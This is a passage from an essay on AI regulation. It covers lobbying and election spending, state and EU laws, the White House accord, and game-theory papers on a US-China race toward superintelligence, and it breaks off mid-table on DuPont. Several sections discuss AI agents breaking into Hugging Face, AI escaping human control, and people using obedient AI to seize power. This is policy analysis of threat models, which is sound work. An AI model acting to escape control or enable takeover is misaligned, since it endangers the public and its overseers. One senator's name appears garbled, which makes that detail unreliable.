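Lobbying has grown roughly as Olson would expect. OpenAI spent about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, according to its filings. Anthropic's spending has also grown, Mother Jones reported. These are tiny amounts for companies of this size. Trade associations also lobby, spreading the work among their members. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the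 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but he signed it.

### Two groups with money

Campaign spending is a better test, because the two sides competed openly and voters chose the winners. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a plan to raise a large fund, help friendly candidates in both parties and punish hostile ones. It copied this plan from the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily on congressional races in 2024. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that donors such as Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $125 million. Anthropic earns about that much revenue in 17 hours at its July sales rate.

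On the other side, Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Scripps News counted for Public First, a network that supports candidates who want stricter rules. The results in this table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
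| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many were in safe seats and would have won without its help. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost. In South Carolina, its Republican arm and a related committee spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

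The most expensive race, and the one both sides cared about most, was Alex Bores's run for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. The backlash may still have hurt Leading the Future. After OpenAI's employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

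By then, the donors may have realized that the public disliked their cause. According to an analysis by The Intercept, relayed by HR NEWS, the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. A simpler explanation is that fewer people vote in primaries and many know little about the candidates, so advertising can have more effect there.

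Olson's argument explains who paid for these campaigns better than it explains who won. Few ordinary citizens who wanted stricter rules organized themselves, and the group that spent the most on their behalf got half its money from one large company, Anthropic. A company that funds a cause can also shape it, and critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that suit itself. But voters outnumber donors, and money may not be enough to win once voters are paying attention to an issue. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe Democrats in several states who ran against data centers and technology companies and beat Republicans.

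Donors also can't be sure their money will get them the policies they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. But some of its influence may not show up in election results. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might decide not to propose a bill at all.

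### What the state bills lost

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill and the first major American one on frontier models. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

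By then Wiener had weakened the bill, partly at Anthropic's request. He removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the attorney general's power to seek penalties for careless safety practices before anyone had been harmed. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, even though a smaller model used for something dangerous could be just as risky.

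A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. An earlier version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who agreed to sign the act in December 2025 only after legislators accepted changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

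Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei calls all three laws transparency legislation and says Anthropic helped pass them. They mostly require companies to describe what they do, and leave companies to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

Colorado went further in a different direction with a 2024 law on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the US Justice Department both sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. A lawsuit can therefore weaken a law without a court ruling. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy campaign group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

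The companies mostly objected to penalties and to powers to intervene before harm occurs, and legislators tended to remove those parts. This fits both Olson's argument and Anthropic's explanation that nobody in 2024 knew enough to write detailed rules, so the changes alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

### The fight over who may regulate

The companies that opposed these bills often wanted federal preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject. The first major attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

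President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to do this. None of these steps was a law passed by Congress, so the states kept legislating.

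There is a real case for a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, told a panel that conflicting requirements are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was laws that make a service check its users' ages while limiting the personal information it may collect to do so. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's own assumption that AI would spread faster.

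Opponents reply that Congress might override the states and then do very little itself. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress in November to handle national and international risks and let states govern AI in areas they already oversee. The 52% of Americans who want the federal government to take the lead might accept that division, since it can lead without overriding the states.

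Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to offer each side something. Their June 2026 draft would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year and blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and that unions and consumer groups also objected. An AI safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, later said of such a freeze.

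In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan announced a rewrite that would override only weaker state laws, which lawyers call floor preemption. For example, if Congress required companies to report an incident within 15 days, a state could still require a report within three days but could not allow 30.

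A federal floor would protect states' stricter laws, but companies could still face 50 different laws above it. Courts would also have to decide what counts as stricter. A state might require faster reports of fewer kinds of incident, and it isn't obvious whether that would be stricter than the federal rule.

Trahan may have to go on alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the rewrite, which would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has powerful supporters on the other side of the argument, including Leading the Future, which backed him in his primary (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*).

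### Why a majority may not be enough

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past opponents in the Senate, so a bill with no Republican support would be four votes short. If a bill passed and Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him, or at least 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted.

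Suppose a bill has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, and has a 70% chance at each stage. Its overall chance is only about 24%. Opponents who cut its chance at one stage to 35% would halve the total to 12%. Because supporters have to win at all four stages, opponents can concentrate their money and lobbying wherever the bill is weakest.

The same system also blocks laws that the companies want. Leading the Future's backers have wanted a single national standard since the group began, and they still don't have one. Without a federal law, companies face no national safety rules but must still obey state laws, so neither side has everything it wanted.

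Even allies can slow each other down. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders opposed a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and investigate incidents but cannot pass a bill by itself.

### Trump's voluntary accord

Trump began his second term by ordering officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI. His July 2025 plan described a race for "global dominance" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In June 2026, amid concern about frontier models' effects on computer security, he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine such models before release. By September, he preferred to rely on the companies. He told reporters, "I think I’m seeing tremendous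 self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

He said this on September 29, the day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of checks that each company agreed to. The first is a set of internal controls to watch for dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical weapons, and to stop models from hacking into other systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them independently, and a board committee receives the reports and must make sure any problems are fixed.

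The accord would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because its controls apply during training as well as after release. It also brings in Meta and xAI, which have promised less about pacing than Anthropic. But no official can fine a company that fails to comply, and Trump called the accord only "morally binding". Lying to customers about having an auditor might break consumer protection law, but openly withdrawing from the accord probably would not.

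On December 3, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, as Reuters reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have a board committee review compliance |

Although outsiders will easily be able to check whether a company has announced a process, they will find it much harder to tell whether the process works, because the White House statement mentions internal standards but no common test. An auditor hired in December might also find that the company has not yet written the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

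The accord could lead to a law, since its text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws or regulations. Legislators could copy its four layers, and the companies would find it awkward to call them impossible. But the accord might also delay a law by giving members of Congress a reason to wait and see how self-policing goes. When the accord was signed, Amodei said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

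### Europe's rules and their delay

The European Union has much stronger rules. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

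The postponement applied to other parts of the Act, which cover high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), duties for uses like hiring, due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028.

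The postponement partly supports Olson's argument. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause and got between 12 and 16 months. No comparable group of job applicants asked the Commission to keep to the original date. But officials also had a practical reason to postpone. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and a rule is hard to enforce if nobody knows what satisfies it.

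The law that postponed these duties also bans, from December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or images of child abuse. Legislators can evidently act quickly on AI when people can see the victims.

### Why laws come late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The last high-risk duties will not apply until August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. AI has advanced much faster. Amodei says that models now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, while four years earlier they could hardly produce one sensible line of code.

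A legislature can write broad laws and let an agency update the details, but the agency needs people who understand the technology. The companies employ most of those people, and they know far more than any official about what their unreleased models can do. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions. Regulators can ask the companies for help, but that gives the companies more influence over the rules.

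Amodei also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. If legislators had banned some feature of AI models in 2023, they might have chosen the wrong one, but if they had waited for proof that AI agents could break into a company, they would have acted only after the break-in at Hugging Face. Transparency laws are one way around this, because they give officials evidence for later rules without requiring them to guess.

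Politicians also get little credit for preventing disasters. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. A legislator who prevented an AI catastrophe could get just as little credit, while the companies that paid for the precautions would remember the cost.

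### How much do the existing laws bind?

There is arguably already a good deal of binding law. The three state transparency laws and the AI Act passed despite industry opposition to some or all of their requirements. Connecticut's bill became law over CCIA's objections, and 99 senators voted to let the states continue regulating AI. Olson's argument would be wrong if it meant that concentrated interests always win.

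The objection is partly right, but the laws vary a great deal in which common-sense safeguards they require. The accord appears here for comparison.

| | Testing | Outside audits | Incident reports | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Companies publish their own methods | No | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Companies publish their own methods | No | Yes | No |
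| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Required | Not generally | Yes | Yes |
| White House Accord | Internal checks, voluntary | Yes, voluntary | Not to the government | No |

California's law does more than the table shows, because a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined. That turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons, so a cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

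The fines differ even more. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at an annual sales rate of $65 billion. The European maximum at that rate would be nearly $2 billion. A fine that large could change a company's decisions, while California's would mainly embarrass it.

Even the European law doesn't limit how quickly a company may build its next model. A frontier company could publish its framework in California, report incidents in New York and pass every test in Europe, and still compete with its rivals to build new models as fast as its chips allowed.

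## Does rivalry between the United States and China rule restraint out?

American limits on the pace of AI development would not bind Chinese companies, and many people who oppose a slowdown consider this a decisive objection. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) break the case for racing into four claims: very powerful AI is possible soon, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, it matters a great deal who that is, and some other state is already racing or soon will be.

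The claim about domination makes the race seem urgent. A country a year behind in making cars can still sell them, but if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could become a huge one within months. Some analysts fear that the leader could then find its rival's nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile shield, leaving the rival unable to threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this fear, along with the view that countermeasures would defeat such attempts.

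Neither government can easily tell how far the other's AI has advanced. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. A government that holds back can't be sure that its rival is doing the same, and its caution may give the rival time to catch up or pull ahead.

A state might race even if it took the dangers of AI seriously. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers being at China's mercy as bad as human extinction. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead, because the risk from building is half the risk from holding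 back.

### A reason not to regulate at home

By the same argument, any rule that slows an American company helps China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that OpenAI has used this argument against limits on training with copyrighted material. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used it against a moratorium on superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute's evidence was that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

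President Trump said in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The month before, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta benefits from fewer rules, but Zuckerberg's argument could still be right.

Some people conclude that the two governments must reach an understanding before either can control competition among its own companies. This argument is stronger for rules that would delay companies longer. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An audit that ran alongside training would use up little of that lead. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models would use up more. A company that built two generations of models a year would lose four to six months annually, and Chinese developers who kept up their pace could erase the American lead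 in one to three years.

An understanding with China therefore matters much more for a speed limit than for common-sense safeguards. Even the estimate for the speed limit is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might also slow down if those models came out later.

### What a race would do to safety

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a state that cares only about itself. They start with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assume, then change them in two steps. They note that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

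| | As supporters of racing see it | Counting the dangers of a race | Also doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Supporters of racing see the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, and often add that technical research can make the AI safe along the way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such research would deal mainly with one danger, an AI that pursues the wrong goals and takes over. People could still use an obedient AI to seize power, and a state losing the race could still start a war to stop its rival. Preventing these outcomes takes laws and negotiations, which nobody can speed up much.

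They also argue that racing undermines technical safety research. They borrow a picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. Safety research widens that range, and tests can show when the AI is about to leave it. But this warning is useful only if the developer can stop. In a race, stopping means falling behind, so the tests lose much of their value. Methods for controlling AI that work only up to a certain level of ability have the same weakness.

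If a race made AI advance twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to learn from each generation of models before stronger ones replaced it. Competition would also tempt developers to move people and computing power from safety work to building stronger models.

Competition doesn't completely remove the ability to stop. OpenAI was competing hard when it paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. But its main rivals were other American companies, and a government that thought its survival depended on winning might not have allowed the pause.

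### Is the prize real?

The other change to the payoffs comes from doubts about how much the winner would gain. If AI improves in many small steps, no single step may be enough to dominate a rival. A state might have to be 15 steps ahead, and its rival could prevent that by stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Only level 5 would keep out the best-equipped government hackers. A rival that couldn't steal the models might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

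These doubts lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, so a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. With these numbers, racing is never worse and sometimes better, so even slight distrust would be enough to start a race.

A penalty for racing could change that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want strongly enforced agreements, perhaps starting with severe economic sanctions. Suppose sanctions reduced the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2.5. A state would then do better by holding back if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back too.

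They think no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races gives others a reason to follow. An American government that assumed China was certain to race, and prepared for it, could therefore cause China to do so. They don't say what a state should do if its rival really is certain to race.

### When self-interest favors a pause

Roussel and colleagues use a model to work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for two selfish states to pause. Each state chooses to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by C. There is no such risk if a pausing state wins.

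Two evenly matched states have a 50% chance each of winning if they make the same choice, so each can expect 0.5 if both pause. A state that races alone improves its chance to about 82%, if there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Its expected payoff is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

which equals 0.5 when C is about 1.6. The paper's other formulas give a second cutoff, at about 8.9.

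| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | What evenly matched states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses, whatever the other does |

The figure of 1.6 means that, compared with losing, a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Most people would probably consider the loss of human control over the world much worse than that. If their governments agreed with them, two evenly matched states would need only enough trust to pause together. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If some of the winner's benefits reached the loser, so that it still got 0.3, the cutoffs would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

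The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader will pause regardless of what the follower does if C is above about 1.4, but the follower will join it only if C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races.

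The model's weakest assumption is that a pause removes all the danger. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. Nobody knows how to guarantee that. If pausing slowed a state just as much but only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, C would have to be about 6 instead of 1.6 for evenly matched states to pause together.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters, American polls, the AI safety institutes that several governments set up, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump later revoked. This is weak evidence of how much leaders in Beijing fear losing control. Two of the paper's seven writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it can be built safely.

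### A prize worth attacking

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race for it. If an American project would leave China defenseless, China would have as much reason to stop it as the United States would have to stop a Chinese one. China could attack American data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using hackers or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small.

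The United States might escape an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing either. The United States might try to keep its project secret, but China could notice the huge data centers and their demand for electricity. China might also hold off from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time to work on safety.

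Racing doesn't give the United States a lasting lead if China can steal American models, and if China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack.

Even a country that avoided war could lose control of its AI. To give one state a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve so fast that no rival could keep up. Its developers would then have very little time to learn how to control it. If they succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. They could use it to stage a coup, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it beat China to superintelligence.

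Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. The numbers are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%.

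Their reasoning also applies to the example in which the United States goes ahead because 10% is less than 20%. The 20% is the chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. If an agreement reduced that chance to 5%, the same selfish government would hold back.

These arguments are a good reply to someone who expects the winner to dominate the world, but a weaker one to someone who just wants American companies to sell more AI than Chinese ones. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. They may also overestimate the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were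 visibly and rapidly improving itself.

### How far behind is China?

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. His assessment fits Amodei's estimate.

A gap this small makes both governments more anxious, because either could plausibly fall behind after a short pause. But it also makes domination less likely, because a state that is only months ahead may never get far enough in front. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months will be decisive has to assume that AI will soon start improving itself very quickly, and that the leader will still be able to control it.

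Freely downloadable models make it harder for anyone to stay far ahead. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 only the month before. Anyone, including American companies, could download R1, study it and build on it.

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun. Their evidence included the many open-weight models, since a government that expected its best model to give it control of the world would not let a company give that model away. They also noted that governments were investing little in frontier systems and that researchers still moved between leading countries. Some of this may have changed, but in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.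 Leonard Dung co-wrote both papers and the one on a moratorium, so the three papers count for less than three independent judgments would.

Downloadable models also limit what a pause could achieve. The United States and China could agree to stop training stronger models, but companies elsewhere could keep improving models that are already published. Those companies would still need a large number of chips to get far beyond the frontier.

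The United States' clearest advantage is in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The best American chip that China could buy with a license was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips. On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on chips in foreign data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

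Bessent has an incentive to say his government's restrictions are working. But if he is right, the United States has more room to slow down than talk of a close race implies, because Chinese developers would struggle to train much larger models while the Americans waited. Bessent instead says American companies must keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using.

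Restrictions on chips can also make cooperation harder, because Chinese officials may see them as an attempt to win a race, whatever American officials intend. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so competition over AI adds to the tension there.

### What China has said and done about safety

China already regulates its AI companies, which weakens the argument that regulation would hold back only American ones. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. These rules deal largely with content, including political content. They show that Beijing is willing to make its companies wait for permission, but they aren't evidence that it would slow them down to avoid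 losing control of AI.

Chinese officials have also acknowledged that danger. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In 2024, a national standards committee published a safety framework that included the possibility of AI seeking power and escaping human control. The framework was voluntary, like most of the promises American companies have made. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

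Such statements are easy to make, and a government racing in secret might make them too. But American officials who cite Chinese investment as proof of a race should also consider this record. Alibaba's $53 billion shows that a Chinese company wants to build very capable AI. American companies are spending far more, including some whose leaders say they would like a slower pace.

### The dialogue announced in September

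In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI. China's Commerce Ministry announced on September 24 that the two governments had held a "first dialogue" on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under that arrangement, but they had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

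Trump and Xi then met in the United States, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing still welcomed the talks, describing dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

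In a speech in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", as quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither he nor the Chinese statements mentioned a limit on how fast anyone may build AI. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

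It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned. Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on November 19 and discussed AI. No public report appears to describe a separate session of the dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

The two governments also described what happened in Shenzhen differently. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent's wording varied too, with "any military decisions" at one point and a "major military operation"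 at another. A single drone strike might count as the first but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

The incident channel is just as vague. The White House did not say when it would open, which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution think tank told VOA that it would probably cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a lower bar, under which an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country would count. By that standard,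 the attack on Hugging Face might have led to a call to Beijing if the agents had reached a Chinese system.

McGuire thinks the two countries may not be able to manage much more than these limited results for now. He still sees some value in talking, because it could help both governments understand the risks and trust each other a little more. A warning channel requires much less trust than a speed limit. Neither country has to give up any of its lead to report an accident, and each wants to know quickly whether an attack on its hospitals was deliberate.

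Triolo points out that each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents, since it can't pass on warnings it hasn't received. The United States has no such federal law. Congress could pass one without waiting for China, and the law would barely slow American companies down.

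## What has made restraint hold before, and could it work for AI?

People have agreed to hold back technologies before, with mixed results. Biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974 until they had rules for them, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of a profitable family of chemicals. Both agreements largely held. But the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built a huge program to make them. These cases give some idea of what an agreement on AI would need.

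### Biologists who agreed to wait

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer the experiments that most worried the group, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

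The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the experiments, with stricter precautions for those that seemed more dangerous, and to keep deferring a few. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, issued guidelines based on their recommendations in 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. NIH relaxed the rules over the next few years, as the experiments turned out to be safer than many people had feared.

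Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, and they lost little by waiting because they had no products to sell yet. Genentech, one of the first companies built on the new methods, opened in 1976, after the pause had ended. A scientist who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but the rivals were waiting too, and most of them relied on public money.

Even a modest prize soon strained the rules. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, and used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Restraint is easiest when people lose little by waiting, which is no longer true for frontier AI companies. These companies also don't depend on a public funder that could cut them off.

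### Why DuPont changed its mind

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer, resisted strict limits for more than a decade before supporting them.

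| Date | What DuPont did |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard |
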